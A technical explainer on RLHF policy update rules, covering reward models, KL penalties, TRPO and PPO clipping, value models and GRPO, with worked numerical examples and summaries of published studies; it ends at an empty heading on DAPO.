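# Policy update rules in RLHF: clipping, KL regularisation and multiplicative updates

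## What a policy update does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. In rough outline, people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a learning algorithm then changes the language model so that it gives more of the answers the second model scores highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one part of what developers call post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides post-training into imitation of example answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a program checks answers, for example to maths problems, without using human preferences.

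All of these reinforcement learning methods need an update rule, which determines how far each training step can move the model. Steps that are too small waste expensive data, and steps that are too large can ruin a working model. Update rules use three main ideas. Clipping removes the incentive to push a probability outside a set range. A KL penalty reduces the reward as the model moves further from a chosen reference model. A multiplicative update, also called exponential weights, multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

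### The training loop

The loop goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A reward predictor learned from their choices while the agent learned to increase the predicted reward, and the contractors compared new clips as the agent improved. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

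Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same scheme to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by labellers, using about 13,000 prompts. This supervised model is the starting model for RLHF. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a second set, giving 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings to score responses. In the last stage, the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, generated responses to 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored each response, the PPO algorithm adjusted the policy's weights, and the adjusted policy generated the next batch.

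A comparison only tells the trainer which of two responses somebody liked better, so the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

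Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate who will win from the difference between two players' points. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, because adding ten to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged.

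The resulting scores are fairly noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on another, the models predicted the new group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. A policy trained with such a model is optimised against a proxy that gets more than a quarter of comparisons wrong, though some of those errors are just disagreements between people.

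### One prompt and three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting model usually gives A, the worst response, and rarely gives C, the best.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | −0.175 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.825 |

The mean reward is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.175. A response's advantage is its reward minus the policy's mean reward for that prompt, so C's advantage is 1 − 0.175 = 0.825. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people with these rewards would choose C over A 73% of the time and C over B 62% of the time. Adding 10 to every reward would change neither these preferences nor the advantages.

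C's rarity matters as much as its reward. About two in three batches of eight responses contain no C, and an update rule has little information about a response the policy has never sampled.

### From rewards to a gradient

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$. Leaving aside any penalty, training tries to raise the expected reward,

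$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

For a real language model nobody can enumerate that sum, so the gradient has to take a form that samples can estimate. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ supplies one:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

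This is REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that the clipping methods were later developed from. It samples a response, finds the direction in weight space that makes the response more likely, and moves the weights in that direction in proportion to the reward.

Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves the average gradient alone, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$. What it does change is the noise. With rewards of 10, 10.5 and 11 and no baseline, every sampled response gets a strong push upwards, including A, and the pushes cancel properly only over a very large number of samples. With the mean reward as the baseline, the reward becomes the advantage $A(x,y)$, and a sampled A gets a small push down:

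$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

In the example, the policy has one adjustable number per response and turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them (a softmax). The gradient for each number is then the response's probability times its advantage: −0.1225 for A, 0.081 for B and 0.041 for C. B's gradient is about twice C's, even though C's advantage is more than twice B's, because the policy samples B five times as often as C.

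### Why reusing a batch needs probability ratios

The REINFORCE formula holds only for responses sampled from the current policy, so a batch is out of date after one gradient step. Trainers could generate a new batch for every step, but generation is slow, particularly for reasoning models, whose answers Lambert puts at 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens. They therefore often take several steps on the same batch. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this reuse as the natural way to get more out of the data, though it requires a correction called importance sampling.

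Call the version of the policy that generated the batch the sampling policy, $\mu$. The correction rests on the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, f(y)\right].$$

The fraction $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the probability ratio. Suppose some gradient steps move the example policy from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The ratios are then 0.86, 1.2 and 2. The new policy's expected reward is 0.25, and weighting the old samples' rewards by these ratios gives the same value: 0.25 × 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 × 1 = 0.25. Without the weights, the old samples would give 0.175, the old policy's expected reward.

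The identity is exact on average, but an estimate from a finite batch can be very inaccurate. If the new policy gave C half the time, C's ratio would be 10. About two thirds of batches of eight responses would contain no C and so would miss half of the new policy's behaviour. In the other batches, each C would count tenfold. Long responses make this worse because the ratio of a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response's ratio is about 145. This is one reason PPO uses the ratio of each token and clips it.

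The correction matters more when a trainer takes more gradient steps on each batch. At the first step, the policy being trained is the same as the policy that sampled the responses, so every ratio is 1 and the corrected gradient is plain REINFORCE. Lambert says that one to four steps per batch is common and notes that clipping has no effect with a single step. He also cites DAPO, a system for training on checkable maths answers, which takes 16 steps, and Tülu 3, an open training recipe, which takes four for its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models but only one at 405 billion to keep training stable. Ratios can also differ from 1 even when a trainer doesn't deliberately reuse a batch. Many systems generate responses on one set of machines and train on another, so the responses are somewhat stale when they arrive, meaning that the policy that sampled them is already several gradient steps old.

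### Distance to the sampling policy, distance to the starting model

The standard measure of how far apart two policies are is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policies agree. For the move from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), it is 0.032 when averaged over the new policy. Averaging over the old policy instead gives a slightly smaller value, 0.028.

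RLHF uses such a distance in two ways. Distance from the sampling policy affects how far a trainer can rely on one update, because the estimates above become less reliable as the ratios spread. The trainer also needs to track distance from the starting model, because it affects how far the reward model can be trusted. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons involved responses from supervised models, with only some from policies already trained by PPO. The reward model's scores are therefore best supported near the starting model. Further away they are extrapolations, and training will push the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. The usual defence is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the starting model, with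 $\beta$ setting the penalty's strength.

A policy can move far from the starting model even if every update is small. Suppose C's probability grows by a fifth in each of ten rounds, with fresh responses every round and A and B shrinking in proportion. In each round, the KL divergence from the policy that generated the batch is at most 0.007. But over the ten rounds C rises from 0.05 to 0.31, and the KL divergence from the starting model reaches 0.34. Distance to the sampling policy returns to zero with each new batch, while distance to the starting model can keep growing. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) makes the corresponding point that clipping alone does not limit cumulative drift.

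The policy's distance from the sampling policy is easily confused with its distance from the reference policy. Both are used to limit how far the policy moves, and both are often measured by a KL divergence. They are equal during the first batch, when the starting model is both the sampling policy and the reference policy. The term "trust region" adds to the confusion. It originally meant the neighbourhood of the sampling policy within which an update is reliable, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the penalty for leaving the reference policy as a trust-region penalty. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) defines a trust-region term around a "fixed reference policy", then names the sampling policy as the typical choice.

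Practice gives some reason to treat them separately. If the limit on distance from the starting model depends on how far the reward can be trusted, a better reward should permit a weaker penalty. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found this with language models of that period and learned reward models. Runs with 70-billion-parameter reward models did better when $\beta$ was cut from 0.05 to 0.0325, while runs with smaller ones gained nothing from a cut. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some large training runs on checkable rewards have since dropped the penalty altogether. It calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, which limits the harm a flawed reward can do but doesn't fix the flaw. Fresh human comparisons address the flaw directly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback throughout training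 stopped their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

The two limits can also conflict. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that a policy held close to both the starting model and the current policy can only search the region near both, which shrinks as training proceeds. They trained against a learned reward model on helpfulness prompts and replaced the single KL penalty with a weighted pair, one towards the starting model and one towards the current policy. A language model acting as judge preferred the result to standard PPO's in 60.4% of comparisons with clipping still on, and in 58.5% with clipping off. The size of the gain may not generalise, since it was measured on one task with an automated judge. Clipping added little once a KL penalty was already limiting the distance to the sampling policy,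 as one would expect if the two do the same job.

### Stability, sample use and guarantees

Stability means that training keeps improving without a sudden collapse, and that repeated runs end with similar results. Rane and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model against a learned reward model and replaced clipping with a smoother rule. When they computed advantages by comparing two responses to the same prompt, the spread of final scores over three runs fell from 0.080 to 0.027, but the average score also fell, from 0.488 to 0.457. With three runs per rule, neither difference is firm, but a rule can clearly look more stable while scoring lower on average.

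The term "sample-efficient" is ambiguous in RLHF because it can refer to generated responses or human comparisons, and an update rule that needs few comparisons may still need many responses. Generating fresh responses takes computing time. Reusing old ones saves some of that time but introduces errors from large probability ratios. Human comparisons take people's attention and were the scarce resource from the start. Christiano and colleagues asked people for few comparisons, using 700 for their robotics tasks.

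A theoretical guarantee is a proved statement about the results of using an update rule. It might bound the regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy, or the number of comparisons needed to get close to that policy. Such proofs rely on assumptions, for instance that Bradley–Terry describes how people choose, or that the rule can set each response's probability exactly, which a neural network with shared weights cannot do. A guarantee proved for one algorithm can also fail to hold for the version people run. TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, explicitly limits the KL divergence from the sampling policy, and PPO replaced that limit with clipping because clipping is simpler to implement. He and colleagues write that clipping ensures monotonic improvement. Rane and colleagues deny that it puts a hard bound on either the step or the KL divergence. They seem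 to be right, because clipping stops a token's own term in the objective from pushing its probability further, but updates for other tokens change the same weights and can still move that probability.

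## PPO in the first RLHF systems: clipping the probability ratio

PPO's clipping rule began as a replacement for TRPO that needed less computation. Researchers developed both methods on simulated robots and Atari games, where a program computes the reward, and only later applied PPO to language models. TRPO was based on a theorem that explains what clipping was meant to achieve and why little of the original guarantee applies in RLHF.

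### TRPO and its improvement bound

The three-response example leaves out a difficulty that robots and language models share. A robot takes many actions in a row, so changing its policy also changes the situations it gets into later, and the old batch has no data on situations the old policy never reached. For a language model, each token is an action and the text so far is the situation, so changing the first sentence of a response changes the situation in which the model writes the second.

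Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a limit on the resulting error. Suppose a trainer estimates the new policy's total reward by weighting the old advantages with probability ratios, while assuming that the agent will meet the same situations as before. This estimate is the surrogate, $L_\mu(\pi)$. It matches the true expected reward $\eta(\pi)$ in both value and gradient when the new policy $\pi$ equals the sampling policy $\mu$. Further away, the following bound holds:

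$$\eta(\pi) \;\ge\; L_\mu(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $s$ ranges over situations, $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The two sides are equal when $\pi = \mu$, so a trainer who picks the policy with the highest right-hand side can't end up with less reward than before. This property is called monotonic improvement.

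If there is only one decision per prompt, the surrogate has no error. Moving the example policy from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) gives a predicted gain of 0.60 × (−0.175) + 0.30 × 0.325 + 0.10 × 0.825 = 0.075, which equals the rise in expected reward from 0.175 to 0.25. The penalty in the bound only accounts for changes in later situations, so it vanishes when $\gamma = 0$.

This guarantee is hard to use because $C$ is so large. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 39,600 times the largest advantage. The surrogate's predicted gain grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence, while the penalty grows in proportion to the divergence, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only for divergences below about 0.000013. Schulman and colleagues allowed a divergence of 0.01 in their experiments, nearly 800 times as much. RLHF usually applies no discounting, and setting $\gamma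 = 1$ makes $C$ infinite, so the theorem in this form cannot guarantee any improvement.

The maximum over situations is also a problem, because it amounts to a separate constraint for every situation the agent could meet. In practice, TRPO therefore departs from the theorem by replacing the penalty with a hard limit on the average KL divergence over the situations in the batch. It solves the resulting problem approximately. The conjugate gradient algorithm picks a direction using the curvature of the KL divergence, and a line search then picks the step length.

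This worked well on simulated robots with programmed rewards. Robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk, whereas an otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient managed the two easier tasks but never produced a hop or a walk that moved forward. On a pole-balancing task small enough to compute the maximum KL, limiting the maximum led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a theorem for the average-KL limit too, though it only bounds how much worse one update can make the policy. The 2015 bound is still a common starting point, including for *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which is about language-model training.

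### The clipped objective

TRPO has to solve a constrained problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient for large-scale tasks. It also doesn't work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with a policy that shares weights with the network estimating its advantages. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted TRPO's reliability from ordinary gradient steps. Write $\rho_t$ for the probability ratio of token $t$ and $A_t$ for its estimated advantage. PPO maximises

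$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval by the nearer end of it. The usual $\epsilon$ is 0.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the interval the two terms are equal, and the objective is the plain surrogate. Outside it, the minimum decides what happens:

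| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | pushes the probability up | pushes it up | no push |
| Negative advantage | no push | pushes it down | pushes it down |

A token contributes $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ to the gradient, unless its probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours, in which case it contributes zero.

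Taking the minimum matters when a probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose updates for other prompts raise the probability ratio of the bad response A to 1.3. Its unclipped term is 1.3 × (−0.175) = −0.2275 and its clipped term is 1.2 × (−0.175) = −0.21. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient, so training can lower A's probability again. With clipping alone, the gradient would be zero and this term would not correct the increase.

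Because of the minimum, $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, so Schulman and colleagues call it a pessimistic bound. It does not bound the true reward, however, and TRPO's theorem does not apply to PPO because the theorem requires a penalty that PPO removed.

### What clipping leaves open

With a clip of 0.2, many different distributions over the three responses maximise the objective. A has a negative advantage, so lowering its probability increases the objective only down to 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. B and C have positive advantages, so raising their probabilities increases the objective only up to 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.30 and 1.2 × 0.05 = 0.06. These three limits add up to 0.92, and the objective doesn't specify where the remaining 0.08 should go. Every distribution with A at most 0.56, B at least 0.30 and C at least 0.06 gives the same maximum value, 0.049.

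| New policy (A, B, C) | Clipped objective | Expected reward | KL from the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 (no change) | 0 | 0.175 | 0 |
| 0.56, 0.38, 0.06 | 0.049 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| 0.56, 0.30, 0.14 | 0.049 | 0.29 | 0.074 |
| 0, 0.30, 0.70 | 0.049 | 0.85 | 1.90 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −0.049 | 1 | 3.00 |

The second and fourth policies score the same on this measure, although one has hardly changed and the other never answers A. Always answering C is the best possible policy, but it scores lower than leaving the policy unchanged because the objective counts the loss from dropping B in full and caps the gain from C. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move further in some directions, but it doesn't give the policy a target or limit how far it can move. The incentive to raise C's probability also disappears after an increase of only 0.01, compared with 0.05 for B. This difference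 matters more with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

Where the policy ends up depends on the route the optimiser takes. Suppose we take gradient steps of size 1 on the policy's three parameters, computing the objective exactly. After two steps the policy is (0.61, 0.33, 0.06), and B and C have both passed their limits, so only A's term still has a gradient. Because probabilities must add to one, pushing A down also raises the other two, and B keeps rising for three more steps even though its own term has no gradient. The policy stops at (0.55, 0.38, 0.06), with B's ratio at 1.53. Its expected reward is about 0.255, near the lowest value in the flat region, because almost all of the added probability has gone to B, which was already fairly common.

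Token-level clipping constrains whole responses even more loosely. In a 53-token summary, the probability of every token could rise by the full 20% before clipping removed the incentive to raise it further, and the ratio for the whole summary would then be about 16,000.

The rule still worked in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks with programmed rewards, running each setting three times per task. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the best version with a KL penalty towards the sampling policy averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The clip's width mattered about as much as the choice between clipping and a penalty, with clips of 0.1 and 0.3 averaging 0.76 and 0.70. On 49 Atari games,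 PPO learned quickly but didn't always finish ahead. It had the highest average reward over the whole of training on 30 games, but the highest reward at the end of training on only 19, compared with 28 for the rival algorithm ACER.

The networks in these experiments were tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units for the robot tasks. The first RLHF systems still used the clipping parameter that had performed best there, 0.2.

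### How many gradient steps each batch gets

Every ratio is 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping has no effect until later steps move some ratios below 0.8 or above 1.2. How often that happens depends mainly on the number of steps per batch and the learning rate.

Published recipes differ in how they divide a batch of responses into gradient steps. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues sampled 512 responses at a time and took eight gradient steps, each on a different group of 64. The policy changed after the first step, so the other seven used responses sampled from an earlier version of it. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, also sampled 512 responses, but took four steps, each on all the responses.

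| System | Reward | Gradient steps per batch |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | learned reward model | 8 |
| Huang and colleagues | learned reward model | 4 |
| Tülu 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | checkable | 4 |
| Tülu 3, 405 billion parameters | checkable | 1 |
| DAPO | checkable | 16 |

DAPO depends on clipping far more than the largest Tülu 3 run does. In that run, the probability ratios can move away from 1 only because of numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

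Ratios can also change for reasons unrelated to learning, such as dropout, which gives the same token a different probability each time the network processes it. The ratios then aren't 1 even at the first step, and PPO treats the random noise as a change in the policy. Huang and colleagues therefore switch dropout off throughout training.

### InstructGPT and the value model

InstructGPT kept the 0.2 clip and trained on 256,000 responses in 500 batches, taking 4,000 gradient steps in total. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward for diverging from the starting model. They mixed in gradients from ordinary pretraining text after finding that PPO alone made the model worse on some standard language tests. Labellers preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. That figure measures the whole pipeline,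 including the supervised training before PPO, so it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping.

PPO needs an advantage for each token, but the reward model scores only finished responses. A value model fills the gap. It is a separate network that predicts, from the text so far, how much reward is still to come. If $V_t$ is its prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward that arrives with the token, then

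$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

measures how much better things look after the token than before it. PPO's advantage estimate adds up these surprises with shrinking weights,

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

here without discounting. This is generalised advantage estimation. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes the sum collapse to the final reward minus the current prediction, which is unbiased but noisy. Smaller values reduce the noise by relying more on the value model.

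With the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, which Huang and colleagues used, the final reward's weight in a token's advantage halves every 13 or 14 tokens back from the end. The weight is 7% for the first token of a 53-token summary and less than one part in 100 billion for the first token of a 500-token answer. The advantages of early tokens in a long answer therefore depend on the value model's predictions alone, and if those predictions are wrong, the actual reward does not directly correct the advantages.

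The usual starting point for the value model makes early errors likely. InstructGPT and Huang and colleagues both initialised it from the reward model, which is trained only on its score at the end of a response. Huang and colleagues printed the scores that a one-billion-parameter reward model gave at every token of one summary. The scores started at −4.87, stayed negative almost throughout and reached 0.65 at the end-of-text token, so the early ones were several points too low as predictions of the final reward. InstructGPT used a six-billion-parameter reward model and value model even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because larger reward models trained less stably and so made worse starting points for the value model.

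Clipping offers little protection against such errors. It removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than 20% per batch, but if the advantage has the wrong sign, training can move the probability up to 20% in the wrong direction in batch after batch. When PPO breaks down on long responses, the value model is therefore at least as plausible a cause as the clip, and changing the clip's width wouldn't fix the value model.

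### What made PPO work or fail

The most detailed early study of PPO's failures in RLHF is *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023). Zheng, Dou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Chinese model on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a reward model learned from human comparisons. Standard PPO, including the clip, looked healthy by the usual measures, since the training loss settled and the reward kept rising. But human judges and GPT-4 found no matching improvement in the answers, because the policy was repeating patterns that the reward model overrated. The better warning signs were the length of the responses, which grew; the policy's uncertainty about its own text, which fell; and the KL divergence from the starting model.

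Zheng and colleagues then tried the known remedies separately. Dividing rewards by their running spread didn't help. Normalising rewards and capping extreme ones, or capping extreme advantages, kept training stable for a while, but the measures kept drifting in the same direction, so a similar collapse seemed likely later. Only constraining the policy itself gave lasting stability, with either a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model or a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied. The bonus was very sensitive to its settings, so they recommend the KL penalty.

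In one of their tests, they fixed the denominator of the probability ratio to the starting model for the whole run, which treats every response as if the starting model had generated it. They expected serious damage but saw only some fluctuation late in training. Adding a KL penalty to this set-up made training even steadier but the final policy somewhat worse.

The value model had a smaller effect. Starting it from the reward model or from the supervised model led to similar final results, but training it before PPO began made the early phase of PPO smoother. Zheng and colleagues' final recipe, PPO-max, combined this early training of the value model with normalised and capped rewards, a KL penalty and several smaller changes, and it ran stably for 10,000 steps. Human judges preferred the English version to its supervised starting model on harmlessness prompts by 62% to 5%, with the rest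 ties, and on helpfulness prompts by 44% to 30%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than for final quality.

Huang and colleagues reproduced an earlier OpenAI system for summarising Reddit posts, again with a learned reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four random seeds each, and listed more than 20 details that affect the outcome. For example, a response that never produces an end-of-text token gets a fixed score of −1, because the reward model's score is meaningless without one. With these details in place, PPO worked well for the larger models, and GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

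Two of the one-billion-parameter runs failed. Their KL divergence from the starting model rose to about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. Both runs still scored higher than the others on the objective that PPO was maximising, even with the KL penalty included. A clip of 0.2, the same as in the successful runs, didn't stop the policies from drifting this far over many batches. The failure was probably due to the reward model, which at this size agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, against 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. Since GPT-3.5 was also the judge, some of the measured failure may reflect that disagreement, but this doesn't explain the missing spaces.

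Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards. He et al. (2026) found that clipping added little once a KL penalty limited each step, which suggests that the clip's modest role isn't peculiar to those models. The need for a penalty that keeps the policy close to the starting model seems more specific to learned rewards, since some large runs with checkable rewards have since omitted it.

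### What theorists have proved about clipped PPO

Clipping does guarantee improvement in one case, when each prompt involves a single decision, as in the example above. The surrogate then equals the true gain in expected reward, and the clipped objective can't exceed the surrogate. An update that makes the clipped objective positive therefore raises the expected reward by at least the objective's value. The five gradient steps in the example brought the objective to 0.049, and the true gain was 0.080. The guarantee requires exact expectations and ratios of whole responses, whereas RLHF uses finite batches, token ratios and a value model's estimates.

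A guarantee that each update does no harm is also weaker than a guarantee of convergence to a good policy. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proof that a clipped method reaches the best policy. The proof covers a variant of PPO, both when the policy stores a separate probability for each action in each situation and when it is a neural network. In the stored-probability case the result is asymptotic, so it guarantees eventual convergence but gives no rate. The proof relies on mirror descent, the optimisation method whose step under KL divergence is the multiplicative update, so it doesn't directly describe the ordinary gradient steps that RLHF systems take. In the neural-network case, the width of the clip changes only a constant factor in the speed of convergence. This is slightly at odds with the robotics results, where moving the clip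 from 0.2 to 0.3 reduced performance about as much as replacing it with a KL penalty, although a constant factor can easily matter in a run of fixed length.

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) stays closer to the familiar algorithm. As a step in its argument, it shows that the clipped gradient is bounded if rewards are bounded and a small change in the weights can't change any log-probability too sharply. The bound contains the factor $\big((1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)\big)^2$, where $T$ is the number of actions. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, which means no discounting, this factor approaches $T^2$, or 250,000 for a 500-token response, so the bound gives little indication of the size of a gradient in practice.

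Other recent proofs get sharper results by narrowing the setting. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on control, considers Gaussian policies with fixed variance. It assumes that expectations are exact and that each update maximises the clipped objective or comes close enough. The smallest squared gradient norm over $K$ updates is then at most a constant divided by $K$, so the method approaches a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) is closer to language models and proves global convergence for a simplified algorithm, PPO-Lite. It assumes a finite set of candidate policies, and its analysis of gradient steps also assumes a softmax over linear scores, an estimated KL penalty and sufficiently wide clipping thresholds.

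## GRPO, DAPO, GSPO and CISPO: changing what is clipped

PPO's value model is unreliable on long responses, and it takes a lot of memory and compute because it is usually about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model and instead samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. DAPO, GSPO and CISPO, all introduced in 2025, keep this group comparison but change the clipping in different ways.

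### GRPO: advantages from a group of responses

GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to a prompt, scores them, and standardises the rewards within the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage $\hat A_i$. The rest is PPO's clipped objective, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group, minus a KL penalty:

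$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\ell_{i,t}\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio of its token $t$. InstructGPT subtracted the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it in the objective and estimates it from the sampled tokens.

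Suppose the example policy produces a group of eight responses with five As, two Bs and one C. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.354, so the advantages are −0.71 for A, 0.71 for B and 2.12 for C. If the group had contained six As and two Bs, B's advantage would have been 1.73, more than twice as large, simply because C was not sampled. About 6% of groups contain only As, and these contribute no reward gradient because all their advantages are zero.

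Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each prompt counts. A prompt's weight can be measured as the sum of its absolute advantages. With 16 responses per prompt and checkable rewards, a question with one correct answer has about a quarter of the weight of a question with eight if the trainer only subtracts the mean, and about half if it also divides by the standard deviation. Lambert describes a disagreement over this effect. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, omits the division because it favours questions that the policy almost always answers correctly or almost always answers incorrectly. However, the policy may learn a lot from a hard question with a single correct answer.

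Dividing by the group's standard deviation is riskier with a learned reward model. If four responses score 0.50 and four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if the scores had been 0 and 1. A reward model that gets a quarter of comparisons wrong will often produce small differences that mean nothing, and GRPO can turn them into full-sized updates.

DeepSeek tested GRPO on a seven-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on maths solutions. The run used about 144,000 questions, 64 responses to each question, and a learned reward model for maths. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. DeepSeek took only one gradient step per batch, so the ratios were all 1 and clipping had no effect. The result is therefore evidence for group advantages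 but not for clipping. The model is old, although its successors still use the same advantage formula.

### DAPO: more room for unlikely tokens

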